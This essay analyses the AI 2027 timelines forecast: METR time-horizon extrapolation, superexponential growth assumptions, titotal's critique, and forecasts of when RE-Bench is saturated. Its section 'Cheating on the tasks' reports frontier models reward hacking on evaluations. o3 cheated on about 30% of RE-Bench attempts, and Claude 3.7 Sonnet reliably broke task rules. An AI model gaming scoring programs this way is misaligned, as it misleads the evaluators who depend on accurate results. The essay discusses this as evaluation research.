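Combining so many differences into one number makes the estimate hard to examine. For example, a reader who thinks Lifland has underestimated the difficulty of poor feedback can't tell how much to change the factor of 20. Lifland estimates the gaps separately in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, and his medians there for everything other than task length, cost and speed add up to 17.6 months, close to the 19 months that the conversion adds here.

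The match suggests that using a single number doesn't distort his central estimate much. It only weakly supports the estimate itself, because the same person made both sets of guesses and the gaps don't cover quite the same differences.

By using a single number, the model also in effect assumes that horizons on real work double as fast as horizons on METR's tasks. If 10 years on METR's tasks equal six months of real work, and the same factor of 20 applies at every length, then Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 15 minutes equalled 45 seconds of real work by a top engineer. Getting from 45 seconds to six months takes 16.3 doublings, the same as getting from 15 minutes to 10 years. If horizons on real work doubled every 6 months instead of every 4.5, the wait would be two years longer.

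The gap could easily widen over time, because AI systems are easier to train on work that a computer can score. A fixed conversion factor can't represent a widening gap, so a forecaster who expects one would have to raise the requirement further or use a longer doubling time.

### What 80% success stands for

An 80% success rate is a more demanding standard for replacing engineers than it seems, because the model counts a task as a success only if the AI system finishes it at least as quickly and cheaply as a person would. Lifland and his colleagues explain how they apply these limits in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), their reply to a pseudonymous blogger who had criticised both models. The AI system has to be as fast as the median person at the company who does similar work. It also gets only a proportionate share of the computing power set aside for automation,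 so a task that would occupy 2% of the company's coders may use 2% of that computing power.

People would also fail often under time limits like these, especially because METR bases its task lengths only on successful attempts. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that an AI system with the same skills as the people METR timed, and no unusual weaknesses, would succeed slightly less than half the time.

They require more than that because AI systems' abilities are uneven. They guess that an early-2025 system that succeeded 40% of the time within human limits would reach only 45 to 50% if it had ten times as long. It still could not do most of the remaining tasks, so the company would need people for them.

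The forecasters might have required a success rate above 90% for systems with such uneven abilities. They lowered it to 80% because they expect a superhuman coder to be much better at planning and correcting its own mistakes, so it could recover from more of its failures. The 80% figure was also convenient because METR publishes time horizons at that success rate.

The simulation fixes the success rate at 80%, because a forecaster who wants a stricter rate can require a longer horizon instead. METR's curve gives a rough idea of how much longer. With the steepness that fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet (β = 1), a system's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon, its 90% horizon is a ninth, and its 99% horizon is a ninety-ninth. Requiring 90% success instead of 80% would therefore add 1.2 doublings, or about 5 months, to either forecaster's date. Requiring 99% would add 4.6 doublings, or about 21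 months.

The second figure is probably too low. If AI systems keep failing an occasional easy task, they may never reach a 99% success rate at any task length, however long their 50% horizon becomes.

### The starting horizon and the pace

The blogger titotal objected that the simulation started every run from a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, even though METR's measurement was uncertain. Lifland and his colleagues replied that including this uncertainty was plausible, but wouldn't have a large effect and wasn't obviously better in principle.

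The arithmetic supports them if doubling is steady. A true starting horizon of 30 minutes would make the date 4.5 months earlier, and one of 7.5 minutes would make it 4.5 months later. The required horizon already covers some of this uncertainty, because Lifland's conversion allows for METR's times being longer than a top engineer would need.

titotal's complaint about the doubling time matters more. The forecast described 4.5 months as the doubling time "as of Mar 2025" and then used it for every later doubling in the steady case, which for Lifland means six years. A rate partly based on one or two years of fast progress might not last that long. If horizons went back to doubling every seven months, Lifland's date would move to late 2034 and Jurkovic's to March 2031.

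In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, Lifland and his colleagues denied that they had misrepresented the input, but agreed that they hadn't fully explained it. They added a note to the forecast saying that the model extends the rate as a long-term trend, but the note gives no reason to believe this assumption.

One way to test the 4.5-month doubling time is to project it backwards. If the 80% horizon had doubled at that rate for the six years before March 2025, it would have started at about a hundredth of a second. GPT-2's 50% horizon in 2019 was two seconds, which suggests an 80% horizon of a third to half a second, so the rate is clearly too fast for the whole period.

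Lifland and his colleagues expected this mismatch, since they chose a rate faster than the historical one. They give much less weight to systems before GPT-3.5, because the very short tasks METR used to measure those systems seem different in kind from the rest. For example, METR's method gives GPT-3 an 80% horizon of two seconds, which they think should be essentially zero.

There is some reason to exclude the early systems, since picking out a shell script from four files has little in common with a day of programming. But excluding them leaves little more than two years of measurements to support a forecast of the next six.

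METR's later results fit the chosen rate better. If the 131-day doubling time for systems since 2023 (about 4.3 months) held steady from March 2025, AI systems would meet Lifland's requirement in April 2031. With the 89-day doubling time for systems since 2024, they would meet Jurkovic's in late 2027 but not Lifland's until May 2029.

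## Does each doubling take less time than the last?

Lifland's simulated median is nearly four years earlier than the date steady doubling would give. Part of the difference comes from AI help with research. Much of the rest comes from simulation runs in which each doubling takes less time than the last even without that help.

Lifland and Jurkovic allow for three kinds of growth. In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in subexponential growth it takes 10% more.

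| Growth | Lifland's probability | Jurkovic's probability | Months to 10-year horizon (Lifland) | Months to 1.5-month horizon (Jurkovic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superexponential | 45% | 40% | 37 | 29 |
| Exponential | 45% | 50% | 73 | 45 |
| Subexponential | 10% | 10% | 168 | 71 |

The waiting times are calculated from the median inputs. After the adjustments for cost, speed and the internal lead, superexponential growth gives July 2028 for Lifland, three years earlier than steady doubling, and November 2027 for Jurkovic, 15 months earlier.

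Lifland's 45% probability of superexponential growth has a large effect on his median because it is close to half. If every superexponential run finished before every other run, only another 5% of all runs would have to finish to reach the median, which would fall among the fastest ninth of the exponential runs. The groups overlap in the actual simulation, but the median still depends heavily on this probability.

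### A curve that reaches infinity

The forecast describes the superexponential rule in words, and titotal worked out the curve it implies. If the first doubling takes T₀ months and each one after it is shorter by a fraction a, the doublings take T₀, T₀(1 − a), T₀(1 − a)² and so on. With T₀ = 4.5 and a = 0.1, the second doubling takes 4.05 months, the tenth 1.7 months and the sixteenth less than one month. The total time for n doublings is the sum of a geometric series:

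t(n) = T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

Lifland's requirement is 16.3 doublings away. Since 0.9 to the power 16.3 is 0.18, the wait is 45 × (1 − 0.18), or 37 months. For Jurkovic's 9.9 doublings, the wait is 45 × (1 − 0.35), or 29 months.

The horizon after n doublings is H₀ × 2ⁿ, where H₀ is the starting horizon. Solving the first formula for n and substituting it gives the horizon after t months:

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − a·t/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

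With the forecast's numbers, the horizon is 15 minutes × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58). The part in brackets falls to zero at t = T₀/a, which is 45 months after March 2025, or December 2028. Because the exponent is negative, the horizon becomes infinite then. The formula has no meaningful answer for later dates, and when titotal entered 2030, the result was a complex number.

The time until the curve reaches infinity, T₀/a, depends only on the doubling time and the rate at which it shrinks, not on the starting horizon. Across the forecasters' 80% interval for the doubling time, 2.5 to 9 months, the date when it reaches infinity ranges from April 2027 to September 2032.

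To show how strange this is, a Reddit user reran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. This adds 36 doublings, but the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, and the median was 2035. The extra doublings would take another 13 years if every doubling took the same time, but on the superexponential curve they delay Lifland's date by only 8 months.

Lifland accepted that the model behaved unreasonably in this case. He added a clarification to the forecast that the chance of superexponential growth depends on the starting horizon, so anyone who greatly lowers the starting horizon should lower that chance too. This addresses the nanosecond starting horizon, but the curve is also insensitive to ordinary disagreements, such as how long the required horizon should be. Raising it from 10 years to 1,200 years adds 31 months if the doubling time is constant,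 but only 4 months on the superexponential curve.

The choice of 10% matters much more. Lifland's requirement is 51 months away at 5% and 28 months away at 15%. titotal criticised the forecasters for using a single value in every run without justifying it. Lifland added a range in May 2025, but its central value is still a judgement about how quickly long tasks get easier. Adding the range moved each model's median by only about a month.

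### Why longer tasks might need few new skills

Lifland and Jurkovic suggest that, for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the later step takes a little over a third less time than the earlier one. They are unsure whether the comparison applies to AI systems, which have relied more on knowledge and less on general reasoning than people do.

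AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* predicts that an AI system will need fewer new skills to get from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks than from one-second tasks to one-day tasks, because planning, memory and the ability to learn new skills are useful in projects of any length. Its example is Mark Zuckerberg, who built Facebook over twenty years without any special skill for twenty-year projects. He wrote the website, raised money, hired people, and changed his plans when something new came up or went wrong.

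Lifland similarly told AXRP that if a system gets better at noticing and correcting its mistakes, it will do better at many steps of a long task and at many different long tasks. Progress on one should therefore bring progress on others.

This does not yet show that doublings get shorter. Ord's model assumes that a system has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, so halving that chance doubles the horizon, whatever its length. Doublings get shorter only if each halving takes less time than the last, or if systems recover from so many errors that long tasks stop being much riskier than short ones.

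titotal doubted that the step from a week to a year is easy even for people. An amateur can do a week's programming job by following tutorials and copying code, while a year-long job needs someone with years of experience. For AI systems the difference could be greater, because they learn from huge numbers of examples and there are far fewer examples of long projects.

The AI Futures Project's post describes the same difficulty. A company can have its AI systems practise short tasks billions of times, but playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours. Lifland and Jurkovic mention this as a possible reason for subexponential growth, because each longer horizon might require a lot of training on tasks of that length. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether skills learned on tasks of a few hours carry over to projects of months. If they do, companies can avoid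 most of that training.

### Must horizons become infinite?

The argument about skills makes faster growth plausible, and a second argument, if correct, makes it unavoidable at some point. Lifland and Kokotajlo put this argument first in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

A system has a finite 80% horizon because its success rate falls below 80% when tasks get long enough. If a system were better than people at tasks of every length, its success rate might never fall that low, in which case its horizon would be infinite. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if a finite amount of effective compute (computing power used in training, multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) is enough to build such a system, horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially.

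titotal found the idea of an infinite horizon unreasonable because it seems to involve tasks that would take a person forever. Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that task length, as they use it, measures how long people take, and the AI system gets more time for longer tasks too. It only has to be able to do whatever people can do. If length instead measured how difficult a task is in itself, for example by the number of steps, there would always be tasks too hard for any system, and they agree that an infinite horizon would then be less convincing.

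In the original forecast, Lifland and Jurkovic put this argument in a footnote and expressed doubts about it. METR scores an AI system by how often it succeeds, regardless of whether people would have done better. People, too, succeed less often at longer tasks, so a system could beat them at every length and still have a finite horizon.

AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, gave an example of the problem. Suppose only one person in 10,000 can do a certain kind of task, and that person takes an hour. METR would record the task as one hour long. An AI system that succeeded 30% of the time would be far better than people at such tasks, but its 50% horizon on them would be under an hour. Lifland agreed that this was unintuitive. He prefers a definition in which a typical expert keeps working until the task is done.

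The argument is fairly strong under Lifland's definition, but it doesn't show when growth would become faster than exponential. Horizons could grow exponentially until they were well over ten years long and only then speed up, which would be too late to affect the forecast. Lifland thinks a sudden change is unlikely and expects growth to speed up gradually first. But the gradual change could begin when horizons reach a day or a century, and the argument gives no reason to favour either.

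titotal also asked what could cause such rapid growth near the end. On the median superexponential path, the horizon rises from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks, without any help from AI in research. A company's data, chips and staff would hardly change in that time. The same question arises within the range that matters for Lifland's forecast, where the horizon goes from one working year to ten in about three and a half months. The best available answer is that a system able to do a one-year task already has nearly all the skills for a ten-year one, which returns the dispute to the argument about skills.

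### Fitting curves to the past

The forecasters' third reason was that horizons had grown faster since 2024. They noted that only a few systems showed this, and faster recent growth could fit several kinds of curve.

They originally added that the true trend was probably even more superexponential than it looked, because companies had begun releasing systems sooner after training. OpenAI was rumoured to have waited seven months to release GPT-4, while xAI released Grok 3 after about one. titotal pointed out that shorter delays would instead make the true trend less superexponential than it looked.

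Shorter delays between training a system and releasing it can make growth in the time horizon look faster than it was. Suppose a company releases one system seven months after finishing it, then finishes a second system two years after the first and releases it a month later. The releases are only 18 months apart. If the horizon grew 16-fold between the two systems, the release dates suggest a doubling time of 4.5 months when it was really six. Lifland and Jurkovic marked their argument as mistaken in December 2025.

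titotal then tested how much the data could say about the shape of the curve. Fitting the superexponential formula to METR's 11 systems gave a starting horizon of 9.5 minutes, a doubling time of 4.6 months and doublings that shrank by 8.4% each. A rival curve, also with three adjustable numbers, fitted almost equally well. Its growth speeds up gradually and never becomes infinite. By 2030, the first curve has passed infinity and the second has reached a horizon of a few months.

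Finally, titotal drew six curves that someone could defend by giving more weight to some of the data, but endorsed none of them.

| Assumption | Jurkovic's requirement met | Lifland's requirement met |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter, starting from the 2024–25 rate | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| The forecast's superexponential curve with Jurkovic's medians, including AI help with research | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
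| Steady doubling at the 2024–25 rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| titotal's gradually accelerating curve | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at a 10-hour horizon | never | never |

The first two rows have already proved wrong for public systems. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon in spring 2026 was about a sixtieth of what Jurkovic requires, and internal systems a few months ahead of public ones could hardly make up the difference. The other four rows are still possible.

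Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this part of the critique and agreed that different curves fitted to the same data lead to very different conclusions. They think a forecaster should still choose one, using arguments as well as data. Lifland admitted that his superexponential formula was fairly arbitrary, but he found titotal's alternative less plausible if growth is superexponential.

Older data gives the superexponential curve some support. Projected back six years from March 2025, the curve gives an 80% horizon of about 1.7 seconds, much closer to GPT-2's estimated horizon than steady doubling gives. Lifland and Kokotajlo acknowledge that they had not checked this fit before publishing and were lucky that it was good. Lifland also told AXRP that he was conflicted about using past data to set the curve, because his belief that growth will eventually speed up does not depend much on that data.

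### A later start for the acceleration

In May 2025, Lifland changed when superexponential growth could begin in the model. Originally, each run either had it from the first doubling or never had it. In the revised model, a run can start with a constant doubling time and switch to superexponential growth when the horizon reaches a certain length. The chance that a run has switched rises as horizons grow.

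About a quarter of runs are superexponential from the start, and about 10% are subexponential. Nearly all the others switch at some later point, so the total chance of superexponential growth rises from 45% to about 90%. The effect of a switch depends on when it happens:

| Doublings begin to shrink at | Months to Lifland's required horizon |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 37 |
| 8 hours | 54 |
| 1 working month | 65 |
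| Never | 73 |

These figures again use the median inputs. Overall, the change moved Lifland's median five months later in the time-horizon-extension model, because fewer runs accelerate early. It moved his median one month earlier in the benchmarks-and-gaps model, which starts counting doublings at a longer horizon, where the revised chance of acceleration is higher.

Lifland reasoned that the argument about skills is much stronger for very long tasks. He thinks extending the time horizon from 100 years to 1,000 is probably much easier than extending it from one day to ten, but he is less sure that this is true of going from one week to ten weeks.

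titotal objected that a delayed start removes one of the original reasons for believing in superexponential growth. If a run assumes steady doubling until horizons reach a week, the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 cannot be an early sign of the acceleration. This is correct, and it leaves the late-starting runs dependent on the arguments about skills and infinite horizons. The delayed start does suit those arguments better than the original rule, which treated the step from 15 minutes to 30 as the beginning of the same process that makes centuries easy.

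By December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo thought they should originally have given superexponential growth a probability higher than 45%. Lifland put it at about 90% when describing the newer model's parameters in his AXRP interview. His main reason was the argument that horizons must become infinite, so the higher figure is not a finding about METR's recent measurements.

### The graph that did not come from the model

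Many readers knew the forecast through a graph in *AI 2027* that showed METR's measurements and a steeply rising curve. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, called a version of the graph the scenario's prediction. Kokotajlo posted that a new system's result was consistent with the curve, but warned that it was far too early to tell.

titotal found that the model had not produced the curve. Its caption gave a reduction of 15% per doubling, where the model used 10%. It also placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, which fitted the curve poorly. Later versions corrected the value for Claude and restored the two early systems.

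Lifland explained that the team chose 15% so that the curve would reach a superhuman coder at about the right time for the story. The curve was a simplified version of the time-horizon-extension model, with the larger reduction standing in for AI help with research. The team had meant to replace it with an actual simulation run but ran out of time before publication.

After the critique, Lifland compared the curve with simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027 and found that it was barely within their range. He and Kokotajlo apologised for the graph. Lifland added that new systems would have been slightly above a correct curve, which would have been very weak evidence for even earlier dates.

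The mistake did not affect the forecast's results, since the simulation never used the graph, but it changed what readers could conclude from new measurements. The graph's curve was drawn to reach a chosen date and differs from the curves the model produces, so a new measurement that falls on it is little evidence about the model.

### What the measurements to late 2026 show

The growth since 2024 may reflect a temporary boost from reinforcement learning rather than an acceleration or a move to a faster but steady rate. Companies had begun using reinforcement learning heavily to train systems for long sequences of actions. Kwa and colleagues thought such training was more likely to raise the growth rate than to produce a one-time gain, but they could not rule out a slowdown once companies had made the easy improvements.

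Acceleration and a faster steady rate are hard to tell apart early on. The table compares the forecast's steady and superexponential paths for the 80% horizon. Both start at 15 minutes in March 2025 and assume no help from AI.

| Date | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter | Measured by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 1.4 hours | 1.6 hours | just over 1 hour (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| March 2026 | 1.6 hours | 1.9 hours | about 4 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) |
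| October 2026 | 4.7 hours | 9.2 hours | – |
| March 2027 | 10 hours | 38 hours | – |
| September 2027 | 25 hours | 344 hours | – |
| March 2028 | 64 hours | 5 working years | – |

In February 2026, the paths were 13 minutes apart. METR's result for Claude Opus 4.6 was below both, but it would have been above both if METR had ignored the model's failures on tasks under 15 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview was well above both. Its 4-hour time horizon is four doublings above the starting value and came little more than a year later, so each doubling took a little over three months on average. A steady doubling time of that length fits the two end points without any acceleration.

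The 50% horizons allow a more direct check, because METR measured them on the same tasks for several systems. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August, the horizon doubled about every 90 days. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 six months later, it doubled about every 100 days. Under the 10% rule, the second doubling time should have been about 75 days.

This looks more like steady growth than acceleration, but the second figure is uncertain. It would fall to about 90 days if GPT-5's horizon were 20% lower, the largest reduction that METR's March correction made for recent systems. It would rise to about 180 days if the public tasks were left out for Claude Opus 4.6. A difference of 15 or 25 days is too small to detect with these measurements.

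The 80% horizons seem to show a sharp acceleration, rising from 15 to 25 minutes in the first half-year, to about an hour in the second, and then to 4 hours within a couple of months. Much of that pattern could come from how METR fits its curves, since 80% horizons depend heavily on occasional failures at easy tasks.

Lifland told AXRP that, if he is right, success rates should fall less steeply with task length as systems improve at long tasks. He thought this might not be happening yet. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate falls gradually with task length, but this is not clear evidence of the change, because much of the gradual slope comes from failures on short tasks.

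The fast growth now looks unlikely to be a brief boost from reinforcement learning. It lasted from 2024 to at least early 2026, and METR still found exponential growth in some capabilities in its November update. A longer-lasting boost remains possible. Companies have been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a low base, and horizon growth could slow when that spending can no longer rise so quickly.

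A faster but steady exponential is therefore the simplest description of the data so far. This is only weak evidence against Lifland's revised model, because in most of its runs the time horizon is still doubling at a steady rate at these task lengths. The model's distinctive claim is about tasks that take weeks, months or years, which are too long for METR's 228-task suite to test.

Even a clear bend in the trend would not by itself confirm Lifland's claim, which is about how much horizons grow for a given increase in effective compute. Horizons could grow faster because companies were buying chips and hiring researchers faster, or because AI systems were helping with the research. Lifland expects growth in spending and staff to slow within a few years if AI has not automated much work by then. If horizons kept doubling every three or four months after that slowdown, each doubling would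 take less effective compute than the last, even though the trend would still be a straight line on METR's logarithmic graph.

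## Predicting when AI systems saturate the RE-Bench tests

The benchmarks-and-gaps model depends less on whether doublings get shorter than the time-horizon-extension model does, because it includes fewer doublings. But all its other steps come after RE-Bench saturation, so a one-year delay in saturation delays the superhuman coder by about a year.

### The tasks and their scores

METR published RE-Bench in 2024 with seven tasks. One is to write a faster kernel, a small program that runs on a graphics chip. Others are to speed up a script that trains language models, train a small chat model, and build a program that uses a language model to solve programming-contest problems.

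RE-Bench scores measure how good a solution is, not just whether it works. Participants start with a simple solution that scores 0. A solution that matches the reference solution scores 1, and a better one scores above 1. People and AI systems can run the scoring program while they work. In METR's tests, AI systems checked their scores 25 to 37 times an hour, compared with 3.4 times for human experts.

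The median person scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 0.6 is close to the eight-hour result, but it came from best-of-k sampling, in which the AI system makes k separate attempts and only the best one counts. The scores used in the forecast allow AI systems 16 hours per task, enough for 32 half-hour attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a good solution, 32 attempts have an 81% chance of producing at least one.

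Lifland and Jurkovic accept best-of-k sampling because the people METR tested could see their scores too. But best-of-k sampling rewards luck, so they leave out a task on scaling laws (rules for predicting the results of large training runs from small ones), which AI systems could do well on by guessing. They also leave out a task that requires building a language model from a few permitted operations, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated and METR couldn't find a prompt that prevented this. The forecast therefore uses five of the seven tasks.

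### Why 1.5 counts as saturation

RE-Bench has no fixed maximum, but METR estimated a range for the highest achievable score on each task. The midpoints of these ranges run from about 1.2 to 2.3 and average 1.67. Lifland and Jurkovic set saturation at 1.5 to be reasonably sure that an AI system could reach it.

Lifland and Jurkovic think the best person would average about 1.5 across all the tasks with eight hours for each. About one human attempt in twenty scored 1.5, but averaging 1.5 is harder, since a single high score may come from luck or from a task with more room for improvement.

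The 1.67 average covers all seven tasks, but the forecast uses only five. Depending on which two midpoints are left out, the five-task average could be anywhere from 1.4 to 1.8. If it were 1.4, an average of 1.5 would be above METR's estimate of what is achievable.

To saturate RE-Bench, an AI system must also spend no more on computing power than a company would pay a person to do the same task equally well. In early 2025, AI systems cost about a thirtieth as much as a person on METR's median task, so about 30 attempts would stay within the limit. The system also can't have other systematic advantages, such as internet access that the people lacked.

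### Extending the S-shaped curve

Lifland and Jurkovic fitted a logistic curve to the best RE-Bench scores over time. Many benchmark scores follow this S shape, rising slowly, then quickly, and then slowly again as they approach a maximum:

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

S is the score at time t, L is the ceiling, k sets how fast the score rises, and t₀ is the date when the score reaches half the ceiling. On this curve, the ratio of the score to the remaining distance to the ceiling, S/(L − S), grows exponentially.

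With a ceiling of 2.0, the ratio is 0.6/1.4, or 0.43, at a score of 0.6. At a score of 1.5, it is 1.5/0.5, or 3. The ratio has to grow sevenfold, which takes 2.8 doublings. If D is the time each doubling takes, the general formula for the wait is:

months to wait = D × log₂[(1.5/(L − 1.5)) × ((L − 0.6)/0.6)]

The table assumes a score of 0.6 in March 2025 and a doubling time of six months. The doubling time is illustrative, chosen because it gives a date in 2026 for a ceiling of 2.0, as the forecasters' own fit did.

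| Assumed ceiling | Doublings of the ratio | Months to a score of 1.5 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | – | never | – |
| 1.55 | 5.6 | 33 | December 2027 |
| 1.67 | 4.0 | 24 | March 2027 |
| 1.75 | 3.5 | 21 | December 2026 |
| 2.0 | 2.8 | 17 | August 2026 |
| 2.25 | 2.5 | 15 | June 2026 |

Lowering the ceiling from 2.25 to 2.0 delays predicted saturation by only two months, but the delay grows quickly as the ceiling approaches 1.5. A curve with a ceiling of 1.4 levels off before reaching 1.5.

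Lifland and Jurkovic drew the ceiling from a bell curve centred on 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. They reported that changing the ceiling by 0.25 moved the saturation date by around half a year, which they considered a small effect. titotal objected that the effect was small only because they had tested ceilings of 1.75 and 2.25, both well above the target. In December 2025, the forecasters added a note that their statement applied within that range.

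The mean of 2.0 is also hard to reconcile with their reasons for choosing 1.5. They based that choice on METR's average ceiling of 1.67, but their distribution gives only about a 9% chance that the ceiling is that low. In the example above, using 1.67 instead of 2.0 delays saturation by seven months. The fitted date therefore looks early, though correcting it wouldn't change the forecast drastically.

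titotal also tried letting the data determine the ceiling. The resulting curve had almost levelled off already, which implied that AI systems would never get much better at RE-Bench. titotal didn't believe this either, and used it to show that past scores can't reveal where a logistic curve will level off until growth has clearly begun to slow.

Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that it made no sense to give weight to a curve with a maximum of 0.5 when reference solutions score 1.0. They agreed that their own ceiling was a guess, but preferred it to having no fit. They are right to reject such a low ceiling, especially since a tenth of human attempts scored above 1.22. But those scores don't show that an average of 1.5 is possible, so the fitted date still depends on a judgement about the ceiling.

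### A slower forecast from the same kind of curve

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) expected much slower progress. They used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two AI systems' answers. The best rating had risen in a nearly straight line over time, so they extended the line and then used an S-shaped curve to convert ratings into RE-Bench scores.

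The forecasters compared six forecasting methods on older benchmarks, using 38 language models. The one they chose came second, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for the best systems. The most accurate method needed results from several other benchmarks, and those results weren't available for all the leading systems.

For RE-Bench, Pimpale and colleagues had METR's scores for eight systems and set the ceiling at 1.67. They predicted a score of 0.73 by January 2026 and a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. (Lifland and Jurkovic give the second date as 2027 when they cite the paper.)

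Because ratings rise in a straight line in this method, the predicted score also follows a logistic curve over time. Extending the curve through the two predicted scores gives 1.5 in about June 2029. On the illustrative curve with a ceiling of 2.0, the score would be about 1.15 in January 2026 and reach 1.5 in August 2026. The two dates are nearly three years apart even though both curves are logistic and fitted to the same benchmark, which is a good reason not to rely on either date.

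Lifland and Jurkovic thought the slower forecast was probably too conservative because of the data behind it, and Pimpale and colleagues gave similar warnings themselves. METR had put little effort into getting the best performance out of the systems, and most of the data came from before companies trained systems to reason at length before answering. Both problems would make the forecast too slow, but it isn't clear by how much.

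### The dates that went into the simulation

The simulation uses neither curve. Each forecaster instead entered an 80% interval for the saturation date, and FutureSearch used the same one as Lifland.

| Forecast | 80% interval | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic fit | early 2026 to early 2027 | 2026 |
| Lifland and FutureSearch | September 2025 to January 2031 | about November 2026 |
| Jurkovic | August 2025 to November 2026 | about January 2026 |

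The forecasters' medians assume lognormal distributions counted from March 2025. The interval for the logistic fit reflects only uncertainty about the ceiling. It leaves out the possibility that past scores are unrepresentative or that progress doesn't follow a logistic curve, so Lifland's wider interval is sensible.

With Lifland's interval, AI systems don't saturate RE-Bench until after January 2031 in a tenth of his runs, and the simulation then adds the time for all the later gaps. This is one reason his median is later in the benchmarks-and-gaps model than in the time-horizon-extension model.

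Lifland and Jurkovic expected the logistic fit to be slightly too fast, because METR had reported no new record on RE-Bench in the first quarter of 2025. That is a reason to choose later dates than the fit gives, but Jurkovic's interval is earlier at both ends. He may have had other reasons, but the forecast doesn't include them.

titotal complained that the write-up presented the curve as an important part of the method when the simulation contained no RE-Bench data. titotal had initially accused the forecasters of leaving the judged intervals out of the write-up, but withdrew this after finding them in a table. Lifland and Kokotajlo defended adjusting a fitted date by judgement and agreed that they should have explained the adjustment more clearly. They had published the intervals, so the problem was mainly one of presentation. Still, a reader who trusts the forecast because it extrapolates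 RE-Bench scores is trusting the wrong thing.

titotal's more serious objection was that the model had no need for a RE-Bench stage. METR had measured the time horizon and its growth in early 2025, yet the forecasters skipped ahead to an uncertain date and guessed what both would be by then. titotal showed that these guesses didn't fit together. In Lifland's steady-growth case, for example, the horizon at saturation was shorter than METR's trend would give by that date, as if progress had paused in the meantime.

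Lifland and Kokotajlo liked this analysis and conceded that it might be better to remove RE-Bench from the model. They explained that the stage was partly left over from a version that predated METR's time-horizon paper. RE-Bench made sense as a starting point then because it tested AI research engineering directly and had human results for comparison. Once the horizon data existed, the stage mostly added another uncertain date.

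### Cheating on the tasks

Reward hacking can make it hard to tell when an AI system has reached even an agreed target. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of its attempts at HCAST tasks. On RE-Bench, METR counted cheating in 39 of 128 attempts (about 30%), and on one task o3 cheated every time.

METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring program, which made cheating easier and drew attention to the possibility. The tasks are also harder, and METR ran them with different software. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it.

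Best-of-k sampling makes cheating a bigger problem because it selects the highest score. If each attempt has a 30% chance of involving cheating, the chance that at least one of eight attempts does is 94%. Many attempts to cheat fail, but a single successful one that METR doesn't notice could determine the system's reported score.

METR removes successful cheating from its reported results, but says it may miss some. On the task with restricted operations, METR couldn't tell whether systems were breaking the rules to get a higher score or had forgotten them, so it left that task out of its count. Lifland and Jurkovic had described the same behaviour by Claude 3.7 Sonnet as cheating.

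Progress on RE-Bench also didn't always match progress on METR's other tasks. *Why does METR score o3 as effective for such a long time* calls it puzzling that METR gave o3 the longest time horizon it had measured, even though o3 did worse than other systems on five RE-Bench tasks. Frequent cheating could have contributed to o3's low scores on those tasks, since METR doesn't give credit for it. A reply cautioned against reading much into so few results.

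### How later systems did

RE-Bench is also part of METR's time-horizon suite, where a system passes a task by matching the average human score after about eight hours. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* gives pass rates on the seven tasks, calculated from METR's records:

| AI system | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% |
| o3 | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 35% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 25% |
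| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 3% pass rate looks surprisingly low given its score of 0.6, which is near the human median. Much of the difference probably comes from best-of-k sampling, since the score includes only the best attempts while the pass rate includes all of them. The pass rate also includes the two tasks that the forecast left out.

When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best pass rate, about 9%. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 97%, and METR accepted its results as legitimate. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5, so not every company's new systems improved.

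These pass rates don't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 reached saturation, because a system that always scored slightly above the human average would pass as often as one that always scored 1.5. They also don't show whether a system could average 1.5 within the cost limit. Saturation by early 2026 is still plausible, because Claude Opus 4.6 almost always beat the human average even without best-of-k sampling. If it reached 1.5, Jurkovic's median was about right and Lifland's was about nine months late.

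The pass rates are stronger evidence against the slow end of the forecasts. Lifland gave a 10% chance that saturation would take until 2031 or later, which would now require AI systems to stay between the human average and a score of 1.5 for about five years. That could happen if the ceiling on the five tasks is lower than the forecasters thought, but slow overall progress in AI no longer looks like a good reason to expect it.

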